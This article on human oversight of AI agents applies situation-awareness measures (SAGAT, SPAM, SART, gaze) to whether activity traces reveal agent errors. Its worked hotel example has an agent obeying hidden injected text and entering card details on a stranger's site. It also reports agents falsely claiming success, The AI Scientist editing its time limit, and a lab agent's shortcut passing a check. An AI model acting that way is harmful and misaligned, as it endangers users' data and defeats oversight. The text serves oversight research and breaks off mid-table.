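# Do Live Activity Traces Let People Catch an AI Agent's Errors? Measurement and Evidence

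## What a supervisor sees and needs to know

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as clicking through web pages, running commands and editing files. Most current agents pair a large language model, which turns a person's request into a plan, with software that executes the plan through a browser, a terminal or other tools. While the agent works, its interface usually displays a running record of its activity, called the activity trace or simply the trace. The supervisor is the person, whether a private user or a professional, responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's errors.

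Companies that sell agents rely heavily on the supervisor. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent or take over its browser at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button only helps someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. Whether a trace gives people that ability is an empirical question, and researchers asked much the same one about pilots and their instruments decades before language models existed. Their concepts carry over to agents with some adjustments.

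### The parts of a trace

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype for overseeing an agent that uses a browser, runs code and handles files, has most of the parts that commercial products show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its screen, which has two panels. The text panel begins with the user's task and the plan, a list of proposed steps that the user can edit before the agent acts. As the agent works, the panel adds action lines, which describe each click, search or command, and commentary that gives reasons for the actions. Collapsing a plan step replaces its action lines with a short summary. The other panel shows a live view of the browser. The system also takes screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside each action line opens the matching one. When the agent finishes, it gives a final answer with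 a summary of the process.

Coding agents keep a similar but plainer record. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, from 43 developers. Each log contains the user's messages, the agent's intermediate text, and every tool call (such as a request to run a command or open a file) with its result. It also contains the model's internal reasoning, but encrypted, so a reader can tell that the model reasoned but can't read the reasoning.

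The surrounding software records the tool calls, results and screenshots, while the language model writes the plan, the commentary and usually the summaries and final answer. Sometimes the model writes no commentary. In one test run in *SEAM* (2026), an agent was asked to book a spa session for a woman. It had access to notes showing that she was 22 weeks pregnant, but it booked a 40 °C hot tub, wrote nothing before the confirmation, and then accurately reported the booking. The same model with its reasoning setting on high booked a 32 °C pool instead and explained the change. A supervisor watching the first run would have had only the clicks and pages to judge it by.

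### A hotel booking in forty steps

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to book the cheapest refundable hotel room near a conference venue. The agent opens a booking site, enters the dates and ticks the filter for refundable rates. At step 14 it sorts the list by price, using a link that reloads the page without the filter. The action line, "Sorted results by price, lowest first", is accurate, but the screenshot shows that "refundable" is no longer ticked and the number of rooms listed has risen from 23 to 61.

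At step 27 the agent is on the web page of the hotel it has picked. The page contains an instruction in white text on a white background for automated assistants to complete the booking through a partner site. The agent follows the link, and the commentary reads "Continuing to the partner site to complete the booking". The agent enters the user's card details at step 36, pays at step 38, and gives its final answer at step 40.

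Forty steps is long but not extraordinary. In the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the typical request needed only a step or two, but one in ten led to at least 20 steps after the first, and one in a hundred led to at least 86.

### Kinds of error

Dropping the filter at step 14 is a wrong action, meaning the agent did something that conflicts with the task. Passi and Singh describe a case from tests of The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. A wrong action at least leaves a line in the trace, though the line may look harmless.

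An agent's assumption may not have its own line in the trace. The hotel agent has to decide what "near" means, and it may choose two kilometres without telling anyone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have Magentic-UI compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and it often used an estimate when it could not find the youth price.

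Omissions are even harder to see, because the trace lists only what the agent did. If the hotel agent never opens the cancellation terms, no action line will record that. In another Magentic-UI task, the agent had to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. It mostly failed because it did not scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's header was in view.

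The hidden sentence on the hotel's page is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. According to a review of threats to agents in *BraveGuard* (2026), the underlying weakness is that agents may fail to separate data from instructions. The review adds that actions that look plausible individually can add up to harm over several rounds of browsing and file editing. For example, following a link to a partner site and typing card details into a payment form each look plausible on their own.

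The last kind of error is a false report of success. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites deployed agents that similarly reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. One kind of error can also lead to another. The hotel agent's wrong action at step 14, for example, leads to a false report at step 40 if the final answer describes the room as refundable.

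### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

A supervisor can use the trace for live monitoring or after-the-fact review. Live monitoring means following the trace while the agent works, with the power to stop or redirect the agent. After-the-fact review means judging the result and the trace once the agent has finished. In the hotel case, the two differ mostly in their consequences. A supervisor who notices the partner site at step 27 has nine steps to keep the card details private, while one who notices it after step 40 can only cancel the card and dispute the booking.

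Reviewing an agent's work afterward gives a supervisor more time and can reveal errors that the result conceals. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory task in which an agent had to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent used one fly to represent all of them. By luck, that fly was close to the group's average, so the output fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers.

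Live monitoring is harder because people have to be watching and have to work out what matters in a record that is still growing. In the aquarium task, only two participants noticed the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Several participants said they would rather leave the agent running and do something else. Developers already seem to work this way. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research in which they did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on checking afterwards. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), oversight tools are generally designed for users with the time and motivation to inspect deliberately, but people using agents are idle for short periods of unpredictable length while they wait.

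### From display to prevented harm

For a trace to prevent harm, several things have to happen in order. The error has to appear in the trace. The supervisor then has to look at the place where it appears, understand what it means, judge it to be wrong, and act before the damage occurs. If each link has some probability of holding, given that the links before it held, the chance that the trace prevents the harm is the product:

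P(prevented) = P(appears) × P(looks) × P(understands) × P(judges wrong) × P(acts in time)

If each link has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.33. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if a trace leaves out half of an agent's errors, even a perfectly attentive supervisor can stop at most half of them by reading it.

Errors can be missing from a trace for mundane reasons. The white sentence on the hotel's page doesn't show up in a screenshot. Magentic-UI also sometimes captured a page before it loaded or cited text without scrolling to it, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues retook those screenshots by hand when preparing materials for a later study.

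*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives a rare list of reasons people failed while supervising agents on manipulative websites. Some missed details because they had a reduced view of the page. Others watched the agent's conversation instead of the website. Each reason has a count of only one to four, so the list is better evidence of which failures occur than of how common each one is.

Users can watch an agent's activity without understanding it, and they can notice a problem and still accept the result. Passi and Singh note that a scrolling log of tool calls does little to help a user recognize that the agent has kept incorrect or invented information from a tool's output. One participant in the aquarium task saw that the agent was not on the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed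 the gap and called the result "probably good enough". It is hard to say that this person missed an error. People's standards of correctness shift as they watch, so anyone counting missed errors has to define beforehand what counts as one.

The last link is intervention, the act of stopping, correcting or taking over from the agent. It fails when the chance to act comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval made after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Intervention can also fail because the supervisor does not know what to do. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once, and found that a person can know when to step in without knowing how.

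Passi and Singh hold that supervisors can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can observe its work and can control it. In the products they observed, builders put most effort into intervention and sometimes control. They put less into helping supervisors understand the system and observe its work, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

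### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers have long studied the links between the display and the decision under the name of situation awareness (SA). The standard model, from Endsley (1995), *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements in the environment within a span of time and space. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, reviewed the model's influence and found people applying it to training, error analysis and design, among other things.

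Applied to the hotel booking, the levels look like this:

| Level of awareness | Step 14: the refundable filter disappears | Step 27: the agent follows the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The tick beside "refundable" has gone and the list has grown from 23 rooms to 61 | The address bar shows a site that the user never mentioned |
| 2. Comprehension | The list now includes non-refundable rooms, so the cheapest one may not meet the request | Nothing in the user's request calls for this site; the instruction came from the web page |
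| 3. Projection | The agent will probably pay for a non-refundable room unless someone restores the filter | The agent will soon type the card details into a stranger's form |

Steps 14 and 27 are difficult for the supervisor for different reasons. At step 14, the difficulty is perception, because the only sign is a small change on a crowded page, beneath an accurate action line. Anyone who sees the change will understand it at once. The new address at step 27 is easy to see and even appears in the commentary. The difficulty there is comprehension, because booking sites often send customers to partner sites.

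Endsley's account of what limits and supports awareness explains the contrast. Attention and working memory limit how much people can take in and keep in mind, and goals and mental models help them get around those limits. A goal directs attention to relevant information, though a striking event can pull attention away and change the goal. At step 14, a supervisor who mainly wants a cheap room will watch the prices, while one who is checking the agent against the original request is more likely to glance at the filters.

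A mental model is a person's stored knowledge of how a kind of system works, which lets them recognize what a cue means and what usually follows without reasoning it out each time. The supervisor of the hotel agent needs two, one of booking sites and one of agents. A supervisor who knows booking sites well but doesn't know that a sentence on a web page can redirect an agent will read step 27 as routine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that people decide how closely to supervise an agent based on what they think it can do, so a mistaken view leads to oversight failures from too much or too little trust.

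Goals determine what is relevant, so a designer can use the task to work out what a supervisor needs to know. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) did this for people guiding 20 simulated robots towards a target. From the operator's goals and decisions, they derived a list of requirements that included the positions of the robots and the target, the state of moving hazards, and which robots were lost or trapped. A similar list for the hotel booking would contain the user's conditions that are still in force, the site the agent is on, the personal data it is about to send, and how soon it will pay. An ordinary list of action lines gives none of these directly, so the supervisor has to piece them together. Passi and Singh complain that many current products start from what the system can easily display instead of what a user must notice.

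Endsley separates situation awareness from the decision and performance that follow it, so measuring a supervisor's awareness and measuring whether they catch errors are separate tasks. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft whose awareness improved while their mission performance remained suboptimal, partly because they had not fully adapted their tactics to what they now knew. A supervisor could likewise understand step 27 completely and still struggle to find the stop button. A nervous user can also halt the agent at step 27 for no good reason and happen to be right.

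### How a trace differs from a cockpit display

Researchers developed these ideas largly for aircraft and other dynamic systems, where an operator reads instruments, whereas a trace is mostly text. A pilot can take in a needle's position at a glance, but a paragraph of commentary has to be read, and its most important word may be missing. Text also presents events in a single sequence, while *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that the cause of an agent's action can lie much further back, in something it saw or concluded earlier, or in what another agent sent it. The card details at step 36 go to the wrong place because of a sentence on the page at step 27, with eight unremarkable steps in between.

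Much of the text also comes from the agent being supervised. Unlike an altimeter, which measures air pressure whatever the autopilot is doing, an agent's commentary comes from the same model that chose the action. If the model has misread the task, its commentary will tend to reflect the misreading. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanations of its own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Screenshots and tool results are better evidence because the software records them independently of the model's account, but they take the longest to review.

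Unlike a dial, a trace lets the supervisor scroll back. Someone who looked away at step 14 can return to it at step 20, so they can rely less on memory. Scrolling back takes time, though, and during live monitoring the agent keeps working meanwhile. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that after missing a point it was hard to go back. Even a finished trace can be dauntingly long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. At an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, a supervisor would need about half an hour to read the messages and check the one-line answer.

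A supervisor also has to keep up with the agent's pace. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Zhu and colleagues measured median output speeds of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. Long and colleagues compared these speeds with an average adult's reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because agents spend time waiting for tools to finish and some of the tokens are encrypted reasoning that never reaches the screen. The totals in the coding logs allow a rougher but fairer estimate. The average request took 4.3 minutes and produced about 4,800 tokens, which would take 15 minutes to read. In Codex's logs, roughly two-fifths of the output was reasoning. Subtracting the same share from the average request leaves nine minutes of reading for 4.3 minutes of work, not counting tool results.

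*From Review to Reuse* cites several studies in which extra execution detail made an agent's behaviour harder to understand, and some tools now show the overall plan first and individual actions only on request. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an outline of the process can hide errors in its execution. For example, "Searched for refundable rooms near the venue and sorted them by price" would be an accurate summary of steps 10 to 20 of the hotel booking, but it doesn't mention the missing filter.

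## Measuring what the supervisor knows

Someone who has watched an agent for ten minutes may understand its work well or hardly at all, and an onlooker may not be able to tell which. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 meta-review of 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, counts 38 human-factors tools for measuring this understanding. Some ask people factual questions, some ask people to rate their own understanding, some rely on an observer's ratings, and some record signals from the eyes, heart or brain. Observer ratings come mostly from healthcare, where trained experts watch teams at work, and would reveal little about a person sitting silently in front of a screen.

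### Freeze probes: SAGAT

The best-known tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. The experimenter stops the task without warning, blanks the display and asks the participant about the situation at that moment.

The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis. The researcher breaks the person's main goal into subgoals, lists the decisions each subgoal involves, and then lists what the person must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision well. In the hotel booking, one decision is whether to let the agent keep choosing from the current list. Each thing the supervisor needs to know for that decision, such as whether the refundable filter is on, can become a question. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good question is clear, concerns only what matters to the person's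 awareness, and has a plainly right or wrong answer.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used the procedure on a large scale. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who wrote the three-level model.) Thirty-one participants spent 24 minutes in a simplified aircraft simulator, where they watched instruments, took over from a failing autopilot, answered radio calls and moved fuel between tanks. The simulation stopped 12 times, at intervals that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes so that participants could not predict the stops. Each time, the display went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on several pumps.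 A projection question might be whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

Researchers score the answers against the simulator's record or against the answers of experts who know the full situation. Reporting the levels separately is best, because someone who gets 6, 4 and 2 questions right at the three levels has the same total as someone who gets 4 right at each, but has far more trouble predicting. Scores also need to allow for guessing, since someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 9 out of 18 in this study.

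SAGAT takes a lot of preparation, and each new task needs new questions. The scoring is objective, but choosing the questions takes expert judgement. The method also only works if the task can be paused, which rules out most real flying and driving. Agents are easier to pause than aircraft, because software can suspend an agent between steps and a pause doesn't disrupt most websites.

### Real-time probes: SPAM

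The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), from Durso and colleagues, leaves the task running and the display visible. The person receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. A single question then appears, and researchers record how accurately the person answers and how long the answer takes. They often treat the delay before accepting as a sign of workload.

Response time matters because people don't keep everything in their heads. An air traffic controller may not remember an aircraft's altitude but may know where to find it, which counts as a form of awareness in SPAM. People should reply fastest when they remember the answer, more slowly when they know where to look, and slowest when they have to search the whole display.

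SPAM questions need the same kind of groundwork as SAGAT questions. In *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, a study of controllers who direct airport traffic from a distance, researchers split the control process for events such as a departure into parts. They labelled each part as perceiving, understanding or predicting, and wrote questions to match.

Letting supervisors postpone questions biases the answers toward calm moments, because people tend to accept questions when they are less busy. A supervisor who is confused about what the agent is doing may put off a question and answer it only after working it out.

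### Six questions about the hotel booking

The table gives two questions for each level of awareness. Half apply just after step 14, when the refundable filter disappears, and half just after step 27, when the agent follows the hidden instruction to a partner site.

| Level | When to ask | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | After step 14 | Is the "refundable" filter on? | No |
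| 1. Perception | After step 27 | Is the agent on the booking site, the hotel's own site or another site? | Another site |
| 2. Comprehension | After step 14 | Could the cheapest room on the list be non-refundable? | Yes |
| 2. Comprehension | After step 27 | Does anything in the user's request call for the site the agent is on? | No |
| 3. Projection | After step 14 | If nobody steps in, will the agent choose only among refundable rooms? | No |
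| 3. Projection | After step 27 | If nobody steps in, which site will receive the card details? | The partner site |

Some questions would be worse tests of what the supervisor knows. "Will the agent book a non-refundable room?" is a poor test of projection because at step 14 the agent might still check the cancellation terms, so a sensible supervisor could answer wrongly. "Where did the agent get the idea of using this site?" has a definite answer, but the hidden sentence never appears in the trace, so a wrong reply would reflect missing information rather than inattention.

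All six questions are about something that has gone wrong. An experimenter would also have to include questions about things that have gone right, such as whether the agent entered the correct dates. Otherwise the questions would reveal the errors, and a supervisor who suspected everything would get full marks.

With SAGAT, the software would suspend the agent right after step 14 and blank both the text panel and the browser view. The supervisor would answer the three step-14 questions from memory, in random order and without being told the results. The display would then return and the agent would go on to step 15. The software would repeat this after step 27 with the other three questions. Each supervisor would score 0, 1 or 2 at each level. These scores are too coarse to reveal much about an individual, but they could show a difference between two groups using different displays.

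With SPAM, the agent would keep working. Shortly after step 14, a chime would sound and a "ready" button would appear. Clicking it would bring up the question about the filter beside the trace, and the supervisor could look at the browser view before answering. The other questions would follow one at a time, if the agent worked slowly enough to allow them. The answer to the question about the current site would stay the same until the booking was finished, but the question about the filter would make sense only while the agent was still on the list of rooms. Researchers would therefore have to score each answer against what was on the screen when the supervisor gave it.

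### When the answer is still on the screen

A supervisor can scroll back through a trace, so the answer to a question about a step is often still available long after that step. This distorts the results of both methods, in opposite directions.

Suppose three people are supervising the hotel agent. Ana sees the filter disappear. Ben ignores filters during the search but always checks the conditions before a payment. Carl is reading his email. If SAGAT stops the run after step 14, Ana answers the filter question correctly, while Ben and Carl have to guess. Ben gets no credit for knowing when and where to look, although his habit would catch the error before the agent pays at step 38.

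If researchers ask the same question using SPAM, all three can glance at the browser and answer correctly. Carl gets credit for something he learned only because he was asked. His response time may reveal this if he takes nine seconds and Ana takes two, but a slow answer could also come from slow reading or a trace that takes a lot of scrolling. Carl also now knows that the filter is off, and he may stop the agent, so the question can change the outcome the researchers wanted to observe. SAGAT has a milder version of this problem, because a supervisor can scroll back to check the answer as soon as the display returns.

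The mismatch is greatest in after-the-fact review, where the reviewer has the whole trace, no deadline, and little reason to memorize any of it. Blanking the screen would mostly test the reviewer's memory of a document. SPAM would test how fast the reviewer can search the trace, which is closer to the skill a review requires, but it would not measure whether the reviewer would have searched unprompted.

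A trace display partly solves this problem because software can log which screenshots the supervisor opens. If a supervisor opened the screenshot for step 14 only after the question appeared, researchers can use the log to separate that answer from the others. But they can't tell from the log whether the supervisor noticed the missing tick in a browser view that was already on the screen.

Methods for measuring situation awareness have failed to transfer to new settings before. Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed existing methods for use in military command and control and concluded that none was yet valid and reliable in that setting, although SAGAT and SART were widely used elsewhere. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicts that awareness will become harder to measure as automation and AI spread, because teams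 of people and machines require more complex models than a single operator does.

### Self-ratings: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the problem of the visible answer by not asking about facts at all. After the task, people rate ten general qualities of their experience, usually from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The ratings fall into three groups:

- Demand on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
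- Supply of attention: how alert the person was, how well they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- Understanding: how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed.

The researcher adds up each group and combines the sums:

SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

On a seven-point scale, the result can range from −14 to 46. Participants in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) instead gave ratings from 1 to 10, so their results could range from −23 to 67. Raw scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

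SART is cheap, quick and easy to reuse because none of its ten items mentions the task. But this also means it can't show which fact a person missed. A supervisor who doesn't know that the filter has disappeared has no reason to give a low rating for understanding. Suppose Carl hasn't noticed and finds the hotel booking calm and familiar. His ratings add up to 6 for demand, 18 for supply and 18 for understanding, so his score is 18 − (6 − 18) = 30. Ana has seen the filter disappear and is now worried. Her ratings add up to 15, 19 and 14, so her score is 14 − (15 − 19) = 18. These numbers are invented, but the formula allows a better-informed person to score lower.

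*Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study that used a questionnaire to record both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them. SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. Most studies that compared SART with factual questions found no significant correlation between the two, although a few found a moderate one. SART scores also vary with workload and with how the task turned out, since people who succeed tend to rate their awareness more highly. The effect of outcome is a particular worry with agents, because a supervisor who reads a false report of success will think the task went well.

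Two recent studies found a positive relationship between self-rated and objectively measured awareness. Wattearachchi and colleagues gave their 31 swarm operators both SAGAT questions and the SART questionnaire, and the two scores were correlated. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) reports an augmented reality experiment in which 30 people each faced two kinds of incident. By the researchers' objective criteria, awareness was good in 21 of 30 cases of one kind and 15 of 30 of the other. The average SART score was also higher for the first kind, at 16.1 compared with 13.7.

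For individual cases in that experiment, though, the correlation between SART and the objective labels was only 0.26, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. When the researchers labelled awareness differently, the correlation fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant. They took this as a sign that their original labels were more suitable. But they were judging the labels by their agreement with SART, so that agreement can't also be evidence that SART is accurate.

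### Gaze and physiological signals

Researchers can use cameras and sensors to monitor a supervisor continuously without asking questions. An eye tracker records where people look (fixations) and for how long (dwell time). Other instruments record heart rate, sweating, breathing or electrical activity in the brain (EEG).

If eye tracking shows that a supervisor never looked at the filter box after step 14, they probably didn't see that the tick had gone. Gaze is weaker evidence that they understood what they did look at. They can look at the words "Continuing to the partner site" while thinking about something else, and even an attentive reader may take the move for a normal part of booking a room. Several of the reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* conclude that eye tracking captures only level 1.

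The statistical link between gaze and awareness is inconsistent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that measured both. Of the ten that used SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation between the score and at least one measure of gaze. Measures that people control to some extent, such as the number of fixations and dwell time, did better than blinking and pupil size. A separate review of driving studies found a link between awareness and pupil size, but did not make clear how those studies had measured awareness. Light, emotion, workload and age can also affect the readings.

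The simulator study by Smith and colleagues was more demanding because it tested whether signals could predict SAGAT scores that the statistical model had not already seen. Participants wore six kinds of sensor, including an eye tracker and EEG electrodes. The models accounted for 36% of the variation in total scores, 26% for projection and 14% for perception. For comprehension, which is what the supervisor needs at step 27 of the hotel booking, they accounted for none of the variation and did no better than guessing the average every time.

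Heart rate rose with SAGAT scores in two of three studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, but it also rises with workload. It takes time to settle, so it suits long tasks better than short ones. An agent's average coding request lasts a little over four minutes, which may be too short.

Another approach is to estimate what people could have seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot followed a person through a simulated house in which someone had moved most of the objects. The robot used the person's position and the direction of their body to estimate which objects had come into view, and so where the person now believed each object to be. The same method could apply to a trace, using the lines that have scrolled past instead of objects. But it assumes that people take in what is in front of them, which is uncertain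 when text moves faster than anyone can read. Kolb and colleagues present it as an estimate of level 1 only.

### How well the questions work

Factual questions have the most evidence behind them. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, defined as the share of studies in which each tool detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores for each level or question. SPAM did so in 64% of studies.

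It is less clear whether the methods disturb the task. Endsley counted 11 studies that had looked for harm to performance or workload from SAGAT, and none found any. Six of 15 studies of SPAM did. This is surprising, since stopping a task seems more intrusive than asking a question during it. One explanation is that a SPAM question competes with the task for the person's attention, while a question asked during a freeze does not. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* also cites a construction study that found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. And a freeze that doesn't harm performance might still change what people know, because people can infer from the questions what the experimenter considers important. The reviews don't rule this out.

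Endsley, who invented SAGAT, compiled most of this evidence. The more than 200 underlying studies come from many different researchers, which reduces the concern about bias, but the way Endsley combined them has drawn criticism. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined the part of the meta-analysis on whether awareness predicts performance. Endsley had counted a paper as fully supporting that link if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, however many other correlations it reported. Endsley's justification was that not every aspect of awareness matters to every measure of performance.

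The trouble is that a paper with several correlations gets several chances. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that with 24 participants, the median in these papers, and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of coming out significant. The median paper reported three correlations, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

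So about four in five such papers would get full marks even though each test fails more often than it succeeds.

Endsley also left non-significant correlations out of the averages, and the rest averaged 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations, the average fell to 0.29, and 92% of the results were below Endsley's figure. Even 0.29 may be too high, because they found another 139 results that researchers had evidently obtained but not reported in detail. They did not reanalyse the figures for sensitivity and intrusiveness, but they pointed out that the sensitivity scores relied on the same "at least one" rule, and that the count of intrusive studies treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The 94% and 64% scores are therefore better evidence that SAGAT often detects differences than of how much better it is than SPAM.

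Sources disagree on whether SAGAT predicts performance better than SPAM. Endsley found them equally predictive, while the discussion in *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes SAGAT as the better predictor.

A larger meta-analysis by the same critics, Bakdash (2021), systematically gathered 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60. People with better awareness usually perform somewhat better, but in some settings the relationship may be absent or slightly negative. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the association with performance as moderate and positive.

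### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon worth studying but warned against treating it as a cause. Suppose a supervisor lets the hotel agent pay on the partner site, and we say she missed the error because she had lost situation awareness. If our only evidence that she had lost it is that she missed the error, the explanation is circular and doesn't show a designer what to fix.

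Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended this criticism to what they called folk models, everyday notions that pass for scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people monitor automation badly because they trust it too much. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things that can be measured, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

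In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three with behavioural, physiological and subjective methods, that the three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved false. In 2015, Endsley reviewed the criticisms of the three-level model and attributed them to misunderstandings. In a commentary the same year, Flach traced the disagreement to a deeper one about whether to study structures in the mind or how people adapt to a situation's demands.

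The charge of circularity is fair when investigators infer awareness from the outcome. *Measuring Situation Awareness* relays a warning that "losing SA" can become an accusation against people after an accident. The charge is much weaker against SAGAT and SPAM. With these methods, an experimenter can test whether a supervisor knows the filter is off before seeing whether the supervisor stops the agent. Awareness and performance can therefore differ, and in the data they often do. The correlation between them is 0.26, whereas it would be close to 1 if situation awareness were merely another name for good performance.

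Many of the concept's defenders hold that awareness is critical to performance, but on average the measured link is modest. They can answer that performance also depends on skill, tactics and luck, or that a study measured the wrong aspect of awareness or performance. Both answers are often reasonable. But if researchers choose the relevant aspect only after seeing which correlations are significant, as the critics say happened in Endsley's meta-analysis, then Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that the concept can't be falsified has some merit after all.

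### Awareness scores and caught errors

With a correlation of 0.26, a higher awareness score is poor evidence that people using a trace display will catch more errors. If awareness and performance scores both follow a normal distribution, about 58% of people with above-average awareness will also perform above average, compared with 50% by chance.

Awareness and performance can also change separately, so measuring only one can be misleading. In the study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, operators got better at guiding their robots from one attempt to the next, while their awareness scores stayed about the same. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two self-driving vehicles, review their own performance and then try again. One group reviewed an annotated replay that highlighted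 hazards and showed what each vehicle was doing, another reviewed a plain recording, and the third had a spoken account. Among people who had started with low SAGAT scores, the annotated replay led to the largest gain in awareness, but overall performance improved in all three groups without a significant difference between them.

Averaging the answers into one score makes the problem worse because it hides which questions the supervisor missed. A supervisor who answers five of the six hotel questions correctly but misses the one about the partner site may let the agent give away the card details, while one who knows only that the site is wrong may stop it in time. A question about the error should predict detection better than a total score, but asking it also draws the supervisor's attention to the error.

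The scores are more useful for explaining why people miss errors than for estimating how many they miss, which requires counting hits and false alarms directly. If supervisors let the hotel agent pay and their answers show that they never saw the filter disappear, the designer should make that change more visible. If they saw the partner site but thought it was normal, a brighter address bar won't help, and the display needs to show that nothing in the user's request led there. If they answered everything correctly and still didn't stop the agent, the problem may be the stop button or their willingness to use it.

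## Measuring whether errors are caught

Accuracy, the share of judgements that are right, is a poor guide to whether a supervisor catches errors. If an agent books hotel rooms correctly nine times out of ten, a supervisor who approves every booking without looking will be right 90% of the time while catching no errors. A supervisor who catches most of the faulty bookings but also questions some correct ones can easily have lower accuracy.

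If people are tested only on faulty work, a supervisor who rejects everything gets full marks. The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes testing only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a large experiment that tested only faulty work. It asked 1,339 Greek teachers to re-mark a student's exercise that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The right mark was 8 or 2. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by about 1.6 points if the suggestion was labelled as the AI's and 1.4 if it was labelled as a colleague's. Because the suggestion was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the AI label made teachers worse at recognizing a bad mark or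 just less willing to change any mark.

A study therefore needs both faulty and correct work, which gives four possible outcomes. For the refundable filter in the hotel booking, they are:

| | Supervisor flags an error | Supervisor flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
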